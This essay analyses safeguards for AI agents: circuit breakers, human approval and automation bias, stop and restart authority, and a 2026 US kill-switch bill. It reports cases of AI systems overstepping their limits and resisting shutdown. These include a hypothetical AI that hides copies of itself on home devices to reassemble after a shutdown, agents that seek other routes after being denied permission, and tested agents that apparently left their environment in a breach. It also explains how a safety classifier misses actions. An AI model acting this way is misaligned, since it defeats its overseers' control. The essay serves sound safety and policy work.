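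A halt can also stop more trading than necessary. Regulators first responded to the Flash Crash with a five-minute halt for any share that moved 10% within five minutes. The Jacobs Levy Center (2023), a finance research centre at the Wharton School, reports that this caused too many halts in large companies' shares, some of them triggered by mistaken trades, and that reopenings were poor. In 2013 the exchanges began replacing these halts with price bands. An exchange now refuses trades outside the band, normally 5% for the largest companies, but allows those inside it. Trading pauses for five minutes only if the price stays at the edge of the band.

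The ministry could copy this by having its breaker first hold only payments to unfamiliar accounts. This would stop about 6 of the 200 payments a minute with the 2% fault, and all of them with the obvious fault. Staff could also tolerate more false alarms, since each one would delay only the few people who had just changed banks.

*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes a similar series of steps for agent markets. The first step is the extra transaction charge for unusually fast agents, or a limit on how often they can use a service. If the trouble grew, the breaker could isolate a group of agents, cap their computing resources, or turn off dangerous functions, such as tools that let agents modify themselves. The last step would pause all non-essential activity. Starting with a mild step reduces the harm from a false alarm, but each step takes time. A fault that does its damage in 27 seconds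 would be over before the breaker reached the last step, so the breaker must be able to go straight to a full pause when the reading is extreme.

Halting one part of a system can protect the other parts even if it doesn't help the part that was halted. *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange* (Brugler and Linton, 2014) reports that halting trading in a share may not improve trading in that share, but that halts in falling markets help prevent poor trading conditions from spreading to other shares. When AI agents rely on one another's work, containing a fault might be enough to justify halting one of them.

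The right length for a pause depends on what has to happen during it. Five seconds was enough for trading firms' computers to send new orders, and fifteen minutes gives people time to read the news and telephone a client. A pause late in the day may do more harm than good. American exchanges do not halt for a 7% or 13% fall at or after 3:25 p.m., according to JD Supra, a legal news service. Trading normally ends at 4 p.m., so a halt that late would leave investors little time to trade. Similarly, a ministry that halts payments at 4:50 p.m. on a Friday may be halting them until Monday.

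### Work in progress and the restart

When the breaker trips, some payments are already waiting to leave and some tasks are half done. The futures exchange halted trading but still let people withdraw their orders. The ministry could likewise hold all payments at the bank while still letting officials cancel them and people submit new claims.

Tasks with several steps are harder to stop safely. If a breaker stops an agent after it has cancelled a widow's old benefit but before it has started her new one, she gets nothing. The designer should group such steps so that the system either completes them all or reverses them all, as a blockchain does with a flash loan. This isn't always possible when one of the steps is a letter or a phone call.

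Exchanges restart after a fixed time because their participants return with new orders and new information. A faulty agent is no better after 15 minutes. If the ministry's breaker restarted the agents automatically after each 15-minute halt, they would make wrong payments for 3 minutes in every 18, at a cost of $1 million an hour. *Distributional AGI Safety* therefore allows full operation to resume only after someone has classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. (Who should have the power to approve the restart is a separate question.)

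*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes restarting systems in a "safe mode" for diagnosis until people have verified that the threat is gone. The ministry could first have the agents prepare payments without sending any, then send 5% of the normal number. If the obvious fault were still present, three minutes at that rate would cost $15,000.

After a halt, the backlog can trip the breaker again. A half-hour halt leaves 6,000 payments waiting, of which about 60 will normally be to unfamiliar accounts. If the agents send the whole backlog in one minute, those 60 payments far exceed a threshold of 8. The ministry should therefore release the backlog gradually, or measure the share of payments going to unfamiliar accounts instead of the number. Stock exchanges also had trouble with repeated halts. According to a commentary in Markets Media, a later rule change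 was likely to reduce them by making exchanges reopen shares in a more standard way.

### Breakers for whole populations of agents

The ministry can stop its agents because it runs all of them. Reid and colleagues distinguish this from a marketplace where several organisations' agents follow agreed rules, and from the open internet, where nobody governs all the agents. On the open internet, failures can arise across a whole population of agents even if every owner has a working breaker, because each owner sees only a small part of the pattern and cannot stop the other owners' agents.

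*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes monitoring the whole population of agents, because many limited agents could together become as capable as a human across most fields without anyone noticing. Monitors would track the most complex tasks that groups of agents can complete together and look for stable clusters that exchange a lot of information. The paper acknowledges that this collective capability may emerge gradually, so a fixed threshold might miss it and monitors would also need to follow the trend. A steady rise also gives an automatic breaker no clear moment to act, but people may have more time to decide than they would in a crash.

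This monitoring assumes that agents trade in an environment separate from the open internet and that each has an unforgeable identity linked to its legal owner. Regulators of ordinary online agents lack these advantages, which exchanges already have. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that intermittent oversight under the EU's AI Act also leaves regulators without suitable tools to intervene in what agents do.

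Gruetzemacher proposes circuit breakers at the facility, national, and international levels. A facility might have automatic kill switches. A national regulator could order shutdowns across several sectors, and governments could agree in advance to cut connections between their networks. A shutdown that waits for a regulator's order can't happen faster than the regulator acts, so only some of these are circuit breakers in the sense used here.

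For an ordinary organisation, the most useful part of Gruetzemacher's design is that the system should disconnect by default if someone disables or corrupts the breaker. The ministry could achieve this by letting the agents pay only while they hold a permission that the monitor renews every minute. If an agent crashed the monitor, its permission would expire and it could no longer make payments.

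Under that default, a monitor that is out of service 0.1% of the time would stop payments for almost nine hours a year, far longer than false alarms under the two-minute rule would. A second monitor on separate equipment could reduce this to about half a minute a year, but only if the two never failed for the same reason.

Both papers propose designs, but neither reports a trial on working agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* calls for prototypes, beginning with narrow uses that people can easily control. Gruetzemacher argues that deploying breakers now would be relatively easy politically because markets, power grids and nuclear plants already use similar mechanisms. Experience with markets is less encouraging about getting the settings right at the first attempt. Chen describes the design of market breakers as largely intuition and trial and error, and China's market breakers lasted only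 days.

The closest thing to a field test of a circuit breaker in the 2026 incidents was a manual shutdown. OpenAI took its compromised service offline on 5 July, but the agents were exchanging messages again within three days. An automatic breaker covering only that service would probably have stopped the service sooner, but the agents could still have resumed their messages after the restart.

### When stopping fails or does harm

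A breaker can't undo what happened before it tripped. Those three minutes cost the ministry $300,000, but if the agents had been sending out medical records, they might have released all of them in that time. A short hold solves this problem for any action that can wait. If every payment waits five minutes and the breaker trips after three, no wrong payment leaves the bank. Together, the two protect better than either does alone, and payments wait five minutes instead of the hour the ministry needed without the breaker. They help less with the 2% fault, which the breaker takes about 21 minutes to stop on average, but the expected loss is only in the tens of thousands of dollars.

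Some of the work may also continue after the ministry's agent stops, if that agent has passed a task to a contractor's agent. *Distributional AGI Safety* would require reliable records of every task that agents start or delegate, so that a stop reaches all of them. Permissions that expire offer some protection when the records are incomplete. If the contractor's agent needs a fresh permission every minute to make a payment, the ministry can stop those payments without finding the agent.

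An AI system that works against its operators would be much harder to stop. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental loss of control, in which fast systems trigger one another, from adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system resists. Disconnecting the systems ends an accidental incident, but an adversarial system may adapt, so Gruetzemacher recommends deliberate measures of increasing severity, each kept in place until people have verified that the system is contained.

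Gruetzemacher imagines such a system hiding pieces of itself on many people's home devices before the shutdown. A small program would monitor the news and reassemble the system once people relaxed their precautions. This scenario is hypothetical and would require long-term planning and access to many devices, and the reassembled system might run very slowly. But the scenario illustrates why turning the network back on too early could leave people facing the same system again. Gruetzemacher also cites laboratory research in which AI systems resisted being shut down.

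The distinction between accidental and adversarial incidents is less helpful when a breaker trips, because nobody may know yet which kind has occurred. A breaker can still be worth using against an adversarial system if it trips before the system has spread. Restarting on the assumption that the cause was accidental would be a mistake.

Stopping can also hurt people who depend on the service. Gruetzemacher generally advises against letting breakers automatically shut down power and other critical infrastructure, since a false alarm could interrupt water, food and medical care. The possible exception is an incident that has already damaged people's ability to respond, and even then the threshold should be extremely high. A hospital has the same problem on a smaller scale, since it isn't safe for an agent that assigns ambulances to stop when its monitor fails.

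Such services need a fallback mode, a simpler way to keep running until the main system is safe. Ambulance dispatchers could return to assigning vehicles by hand. The ministry could use ordinary software to pay regular pensions from last month's list while officials handle urgent claims themselves. At 5 minutes per claim, 20 officials can process 240 an hour, compared with the agents' 12,000, so somebody has to decide beforehand which claims are urgent. Some payments would go to people who have died since last month, but this may be much easier to correct than a month without pensions.

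A fallback must not share the fault that stopped the main system. Switching to a second AI agent built on the same model, or to a corrupted copy of last month's list, would achieve little. Staff also need to practice doing the work themselves regularly, or they may no longer be able to do it when the agents stop.

These preparations make people more likely to use the breaker. Gruetzemacher argues that decision-makers will be readier to authorise an emergency shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable. The same is true of the official who sets the ministry's threshold. If a false alarm means that pensioners miss a meal, people will constantly press the official to raise the threshold until the breaker never trips. Nobody will have much reason to object if a false alarm only switches regular pensions to last month's list for half an hour.

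## Deciding where a human must approve

A circuit breaker stops the ministry's agents only after a fault has begun. The ministry may want a person to approve some payments before any money moves. Human approval is probably the most familiar safeguard against automated mistakes, but it easily becomes a formality.

### Approving, watching and setting limits

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three forms of human oversight. With a human in the loop, someone must approve each action before the system takes it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while someone watches and can intervene. With a human over the loop, people set the system's goals and limits and review its overall results, but don't follow individual actions.

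An official who releases each payment is in the loop, while one who watches a screen with a stop button is on the loop. Parliament is over the loop when it decides who is entitled to a pension and how much the agents may risk on one fault.

How quickly people must act depends on whether they approve actions, monitor them, or set limits in advance. A payment that needs approval can wait as long as the reviewer likes, so the difficulty is the number of payments. Monitoring works only if staff can respond before the harm is done. Setting limits can take months, provided they are in place before the agents start work.

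Collective authority mostly works by setting the rules for decisions, not by making each one. A parliament can't approve 288,000 payments a day, but it can decide which ones an official must approve and on what grounds.

### Signatures without judgment

In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for a theft of watches from a shop that he had not committed. A facial recognition search had matched a still from the shop's cameras to his driving licence photo. The match report carried a printed warning that it was not grounds for an arrest. A security contractor who had seen only the camera footage then picked Williams out of six photographs, and a detective obtained a warrant. Several people had approved the identification by then, but all their evidence came from the same footage.

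*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies that rely on human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and 7 require "meaningful" human input. An agency can avoid a restriction on solely automated decisions by having someone sign them. Discretion lets officials overrule the algorithm but doesn't give them the time or knowledge to do so. Requiring "meaningful" input is a better standard, but an agency still needs to know how to meet it.

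Green concludes that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them. The policies then make flawed algorithms look safe enough to adopt, and they let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm.

Having a person formally approve a decision has become a less reliable way to avoid EU rules on automated decisions. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, even when the lender formally makes the final decision.

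*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes two tests of whether human control is real. The system's behaviour should respond to the human's reasons, and it should be traceable to someone who understood the system and could influence it. The Detroit warrant can be traced to a detective, but the detective could not have known why the software selected Williams.

### Six reviewers, and who chooses their cases

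Suppose an official needs three minutes to check a payment properly against the claim and the recipient's records. At 200 payments a minute, 600 officials would have to be working at once. Covering nights, weekends and holidays would take about 3,000 officials.

If the ministry sends only 1% of payments for review, it needs six officials working at a time, assuming payments arrive at a steady rate. If payments arrive at random, six officials with no slack fall further and further behind, but eight could keep the average wait to about half a minute.

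The remaining 99% of payments go out without human judgment, so the ministry has to choose the 1% well. If it chooses at random while 2% of payments are going to the wrong people, a wrong payment reaches a reviewer about every 25 minutes. If the reviewer recognises the first one, the fault will have cost about $50,000, compared with $8.6 million when staff took three days to notice. Random review is good for discovering faults, but it does little to prevent individual mistakes because it holds back only one wrong payment in a hundred.

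The ministry could instead review only payments to unfamiliar accounts, which are normally 1% of the total and which its circuit breaker already counts. During the same fault, reviewers would receive about six payments a minute, four of them wrong. Eight reviewers can check fewer than three a minute, so after an hour about 200 payments would be waiting. None of those would have left the bank, and the growing queue would be a warning. Like the breaker, this rule would miss any fault that sent money to familiar accounts.

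Letting the agents refer cases they are unsure about would take little effort, but an agent that has misread a rule may show no sign of uncertainty.

A separate AI model could decide which actions need human approval. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Anthropic does this in Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software. A classifier model judges the agent's riskier actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway its decision. After a block, the agent normally looks for a safer method. The system pauses for human input only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

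Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, and it let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. It also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions by mistake. Fifty-two cases are too few for a precise rate, and the test covered computer commands rather than payments. But if the ministry's classifier had the same miss rate, it would let through about 40 wrong payments an hour.

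The ministry would probably do best to review payments to unfamiliar accounts plus a random 0.1% of all payments. The random sample would require less than one extra reviewer at a time. On average, it would catch a fault affecting 2% of payments after about four hours, by which time the fault would have cost about $500,000. It would also catch kinds of fault that the main rule misses, as long as reviewers could recognise them.

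Whoever writes the selection rule decides which mistakes no human will see, so parliament should approve the rule and an auditor outside the ministry should draw the random sample. Leaving the rule to the supplier would give the supplier part of parliament's authority. Users of Claude Code can edit its classifier's rules, but the classifier comes with more than twenty defaults for what to block, and busy organisations often leave defaults unchanged.

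### How much people catch

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system. In 2023 they asked 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany to pick one job or loan applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some staff worked alone, some had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others had advice from an AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

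The researchers told people using the discriminatory AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. These people still followed its advice as often as others followed the fair AI's advice.

This wasn't necessarily careless, because the staff earned more if they chose applicants who performed well, and the discriminatory AI was somewhat more accurate in the researchers' checks, at about 92% against 85%. Employers often create similar incentives. In later interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the research, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

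*BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment with a larger effect, in which people who selected equally across racial groups on their own followed a race-biased AI's preferences up to 90% of the time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites an example of the opposite problem, a 2018 study by Stevenson in which Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk-scoring tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier practice.

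Coding agents may ask for permission hundreds of times a day, so they provide data on approval in everyday work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone proves little. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently exercise judgment when they have something substantial to consider. Many don't want the smaller requests at all, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with approval switched off.

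As people gain experience with an AI agent, they seem to shift from approving its actions to watching them. The Decoder reports that, in an Anthropic study of usage, new users let the agent run without approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt more often, at about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Watching instead of approving is reasonable when programmers can restore an earlier version of their files, but it would be a poor choice for payments that nobody can recover.

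To test how much protection approvals give, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6%, refused it. A classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers refused only six commands that the classifier had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

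Anthropic has a commercial interest in people accepting automatic review. The testers also weren't risking their own files, and programmers protecting real work might be more careful. But low stakes are a weaker explanation for the fall over a session, since the testers had just as little at stake at the beginning. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

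Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence, because people may choose manual approval when the work is riskier.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people supervise AI agents better when they set the rules beforehand. Each of 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent for a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. One group decided whether to approve each action, another relied on automated review, and a third first wrote standing rules for types of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

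The people who had to approve or reject each action blocked about 60% of the unwanted ones, while those who wrote rules blocked about 40%. The rule-writers could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This postponed the decision, and they usually said yes when asked. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group.

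This is one preprint by a single author, and the three arrangements differed in several ways, but its main lesson applies to parliaments too. A law that tells the ministry to refer difficult cases to an official is an "ask" rule. It leaves the decision to a tired official with a backlog of cases, even though it sounds like a limit.

Yan's participants did much better than Anthropic's testers. The tasks were different, but one likely reason is that 7 of the 18 actions in Yan's study were bad, while Anthropic's testers had only one bad request to catch in a whole session. People are more likely to miss something they rarely see. The ministry's wrong payments will normally be rare, so its reviewers may perform more like Anthropic's testers. If they recognised only 13.6% of the wrong payments they saw, the random 1% sample would take about three hours, instead of 25 minutes, to reveal the 2%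 fault.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most research on oversight is either conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks. These experiments also use artificial tasks, but reports from actual use point the same way. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request gave too little information to judge; some cases fell into both groups. For example, a request might show a short command that starts a script but not what the script will do. The reports cover only things that went wrong, so they can't show how often approval prevented damage.

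### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, overrule it and stop the system safely. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

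Article 14 generally doesn't require anyone to approve each action, so a human on the loop can be enough. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as comparing a face on camera footage with a database. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control or asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

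How much a second reviewer adds depends on whether the two work independently. If each detects 90% of false matches, two independent reviewers together detect 99%, but they detect only 90% if the second accepts whatever the first has signed. Two independent reviewers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would detect about 25%. In Detroit, more than two people confirmed the match, but they all relied on the same footage.

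EU lawmakers have delayed these duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulating AI Agents* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The two-person rule applies from the December 2027 date.

Even then, the Act may not cover many agents. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones, and that the oversight duties suit conventional software better than systems meant to work largely without people. If the ministry were in the EU, its agents would probably count as high-risk for assessing who qualified for a benefit, but might not for only sending payments that officials had already decided on.

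The duty to keep people aware of automation bias also looks weak, because the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment followed the discriminatory AI even after receiving a direct warning about it.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

Approval is hardest to arrange in war, where a delay or a mistake can kill people. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. The Turkish broadcaster Anews points out that the operator may not know exactly what, when or where the weapon will hit.

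The case against requiring human approval begins with missile defence. A missile flying just above the sea at 300 metres a second covers 15 kilometres in 50 seconds, and one three times as fast takes about 17. A ship's crew must detect it, decide and fire within that time, and several missiles may arrive together. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. Supporters of autonomy apply the same reasoning to other weapons and argue that a side that waits for human approval will lose to one that does not.

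When a weapon must fire too quickly for a person to approve each shot, people can give approval earlier. For example, a captain decides when to switch on a ship's gun, and people have set narrow limits on its use: it protects one ship against fast objects that don't look much like anything civilian. The need for fast defence is a much weaker argument for a weapon that searches a town for people to attack, because the attacker usually chooses when to strike and could take longer to check.

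Speed also makes mistakes more likely. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) describes the concern that faster operations leave less time to verify information and judge whether an attack is legal, and that operators may start confirming a computer's recommendations automatically.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both of its crew, even though there was a person in the loop. The Patriot system had classified the jet as an enemy missile. British investigators found that the battery's operators had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If the operators had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

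Having more time doesn't guarantee that people use it. +972 Magazine reported in 2024, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that officers spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a target in Gaza, mainly to check that the target was a man. The army responded that its analysts must examine targets independently. Prompt Media notes that systems like Lavender help people choose targets and are not themselves autonomous weapons. A treaty that covered only autonomous weapons could therefore leave this practice untouched if it treated any human signature as control.

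Governments have discussed such a treaty for more than ten years under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. In September 2026 government experts agreed on possible elements of an agreement. Campaigners then asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). The conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November instead gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Meanwhile, the general laws of war still apply to these weapons.

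The convention works by consensus, so a few states can block what most members want. In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had backed negotiations, but major military powers, reportedly including the United States and Russia, opposed an immediate mandate for binding rules. Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" because a binding treaty remains possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity.

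Both assessments are reasonable, but armies can continue to adopt such weapons while the experts work. Amnesty International wanted negotiations to begin before the weapons became entrenched in military practice. Supporters of a treaty could turn to the General Assembly, which doesn't need consensus, but states that stayed out of the treaty would not have to follow it.

### When approval is worth having

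Reviewers need few enough decisions to give each one their attention. Anthropic's testers rarely refused anything after 50 requests. At three minutes each, 50 payments take two and a half hours, which is a sensible first guess at how long a reviewer should work before a long break. Asking reviewers about larger choices also helps. An official might learn more from reviewing the agents' plan for a month's flood grants than from clicking through a thousand separate grants. Claude Code's users, similarly, challenge plans far more often than commands.

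A minimum review time can protect reviewers from their own habit of rushing and from managers who press them to go faster. The software could keep the approval button inactive for the first minute. Reviewers could still spend that minute reading something else, so the ministry must also drop any target that rewards them for clearing the queue.

Reviewers need independent information at least as much as time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. The ministry's reviewers could therefore read the claim and record their own decision before seeing the agent's. Detroit's police adopted a similar principle in 2024, when they settled Williams's lawsuit. They may no longer arrest someone solely because of a facial recognition match, or because a witness picked the person from a line-up that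 directly followed such a match.

Reviewers also need to see what will happen if they approve the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that permission requests should show whether someone can undo it and how. A payment request could state that the bank can recall the money until midnight.

Finally, reviewers must be free to refuse. A reviewer who has to write a report after each refusal but not after an approval has an incentive to approve. The refusal must also hold. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for alternative paths after someone denies them permission, so the ministry should block payment of that claim by any route, not only the transaction the reviewer rejected.

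The ministry can test all of this with planted faults like those it uses to time detection. Airport security services do something similar when they insert images of weapons into their scanners' pictures. A reviewer handles about 140 payments in a seven-hour day. If one in 50 contains a planted fault, the reviewer will see about three a day, which lets the ministry measure the detection rate and gives reviewers a reason to stay alert.

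Before an agency starts using an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show, with such evidence, that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process and could reject it. If the ministry's reviewers caught only 14% of planted faults in a trial, parliament could insist on a long hold or refuse to allow the agents.

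This process would take months, during which the ministry may replace the model behind its agents several times. Parliament could therefore approve a minimum detection rate and require a new trial after each major change. Green's proposal covers only government algorithms, so it would not apply to a company's agents unless Parliament extended it.

### Signs that approval has failed

Several of these signs will appear in ordinary records before anything goes badly wrong:

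- Reviewers approve nearly everything, including the planted faults. A high approval rate without plants may only mean that most payments are correct.
- Cases that need three minutes typically take ten seconds.
- Refusals become rarer late in a shift or when the queue is long.
- Staff turn approval off or grant broad standing permissions. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that even repeated approval may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver, so managers should not read it as growing trust.
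- Something that a reviewer refused happens anyway by another route.
- Nobody can name a recent decision that a reviewer changed.
- After an accident, the organisation disciplines the reviewer and leaves the system, the workload and the selection rule as they were.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in that last position a "moral crumple zone". The operator absorbs the blame and protects the organisation that built or bought the system, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Green gives the Detroit arrest as an example, because the people operating the facial recognition system took the blame.

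A reviewer who approves an obvious error despite having enough time, good information and the power to refuse should answer for it. But if the ministry expects 180 reviews an hour, the reviewer has 20 seconds for each payment, and an inquiry into a wrong payment should begin with whoever set that target.

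## Deciding who may stop a system and who may restart it

The ministry could cut its decision time from 30 minutes to 5 by letting the official on duty halt payments. That would give the official a good deal of power, because anyone who can hold up 200 payments a minute can favour or punish the people waiting for them. The official could also do harm by failing to stop a fault. Asking parliament to vote on each stop would spread the power, but the money would be paid out before parliament could debate the matter.

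Stop authority is the recognised power of a named person or body to halt a system, not just to advise a halt. When a stop has to be fast, only a few people can hold this authority, and it gives them power over everyone who depends on the system. Its designers have to decide how many people hold it, what they may do with it and when it expires.

### One holder, several, a quorum or a machine

Suppose the ministry has five officials it could trust to stop the system. Each has an 80% chance of answering a call within five minutes, and anyone who answers will recognise a real fault. In a false alarm, each has a 10% chance of ordering a stop. If the officials act independently, the arrangements compare as follows.

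| Who can stop payments | Chance of stopping a real fault within five minutes | Chance of a mistaken stop in a false alarm | Whom an outsider must win over to prevent a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One official | 80% | 10% | That official |
| Any one of five | 99.97% | 41% | All five |
| Any three of five together | 94% | 0.9% | Three of the five |
| A circuit breaker, with officials ratifying later | Depends on what it measures | Depends on the threshold | Whoever sets the threshold |

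A single official is easy to hold responsible but can't be reached one time in five. If any of the five officials can stop the system alone, somebody will almost always stop a real fault, but there will also be many needless stops. Requiring three to agree nearly eliminates needless stops, but about 6 real faults in 100 will keep running, at a cost of $100,000 a minute, while staff try to reach more officials.

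The figures overstate the reliability of every arrangement that involves several people, because they don't account for problems that affect them all at once. The five officials may all be at the same event, or all be looking at the same misleading screen.

An automatic stop with later ratification halts the system quickly and gives officials time to consider what to do next. The breaker halts payments after three minutes, and three of the five officials then have, say, two hours to confirm the halt or begin a restart. Whoever chooses the threshold holds much of the power, and parliament can approve that threshold months ahead. But a breaker detects only the faults it is set up to measure, so the ministry would still want a manual stop that any one of the five could use, with the same two-hour deadline for ratification.

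### Why restarting needs its own rule

A mistaken half-hour stop delays 6,000 payments, whereas a mistaken restart that lasts half an hour sends $3 million to the wrong people. Stopping is also urgent, while restarting seldom is unless the stop is hurting someone. These are good reasons to let one person stop the agents but require several people, and some evidence, to restart them.

Rosenbacke and colleagues give two examples of a stop that one person can order. Before a rocket launch, controllers poll every station, and a single "no-go" holds the launch. On a Toyota production line, any worker can pull a cord that stops the factory, and nobody may punish them for it. In neither case can the person who ordered the stop decide alone when work resumes.

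The decision to restart should also belong to people with less at stake in it. The team that runs the agents is under pressure to clear the backlog, and the official who stopped them may not want to admit a mistake. OpenAI might have taken longer to decide to resume its hacking tests in July if someone outside the testing team had had the right to ask for a written explanation first.

A lone official could still defeat such a rule by stopping the agents again a minute after every restart. The ministry could prevent this by requiring new evidence before the same person can stop them again.

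Whoever controls the restart also has bargaining power over the system's owner, who loses money every day the system is off and may agree to almost anything to get it back. The conditions for restarting therefore need to be in writing before the system is stopped, or whoever controls the restart can make them up afterwards.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would give this kind of authority to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917.

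It covers AI systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing power at American cloud prices. The company must offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Systems run only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Secretary, acting through the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, would update these definitions by rule within 90 days and then every year.

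Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from answering, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. In writing the detailed rules, the Secretary must consider milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

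The power to give orders begins only when the Secretary determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. Four kinds of event qualify:

- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage.
- It hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitor or a shutdown mechanism.
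- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The ministry's obvious fault would have to run for almost 17 hours to reach the damage threshold. The other three require no damage and are much easier to meet, so most of the Secretary's discretion comes from them.

Before giving an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but does not need their agreement. The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company must then preserve the model and its records, tell users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary must verify this and report the order to Congress, though the bill sets no deadline for reporting.

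A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it must obey in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The penalty is up to $2 million a day for breaking the Act and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the higher rate, 25 days of defiance would cost $500 million, which equals a year's qualifying revenue for the smallest company covered.

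The bill is much weaker on restarting. It sets no expiry date for an order and no condition for lifting one. Because the right to ask for reconsideration lasts only 48 hours, a company that repairs its model on the tenth day has no formal way to ask the Secretary to let it resume. It would have to go to court or wait for the Secretary to lift the order. Two added sentences could fix most of this. One would end every order after a fixed period unless the Secretary renews it with reasons. The other would give the company a right to a fresh decision once it can show that it has repaired the model.

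As of 26 November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it isn't, he can reintroduce it in the next House, which his party will control and where he will hold the party's fourth-highest post.

### Whether it would have reached the Hugging Face breach

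The bill's text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed that it had been attacked and eight days before OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack. Commentators usually connect the bill with the attack, which may have hastened its introduction. But the drafting had started without it, and that may be why the bill suits the attack so poorly.

The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a structured test. The government's lawyers could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agents left that environment when they reached another company's live systems. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the bill sets no such condition for "other structured testing". Either reading is possible, and a company facing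 $20 million a day would certainly argue for the one that favors it.

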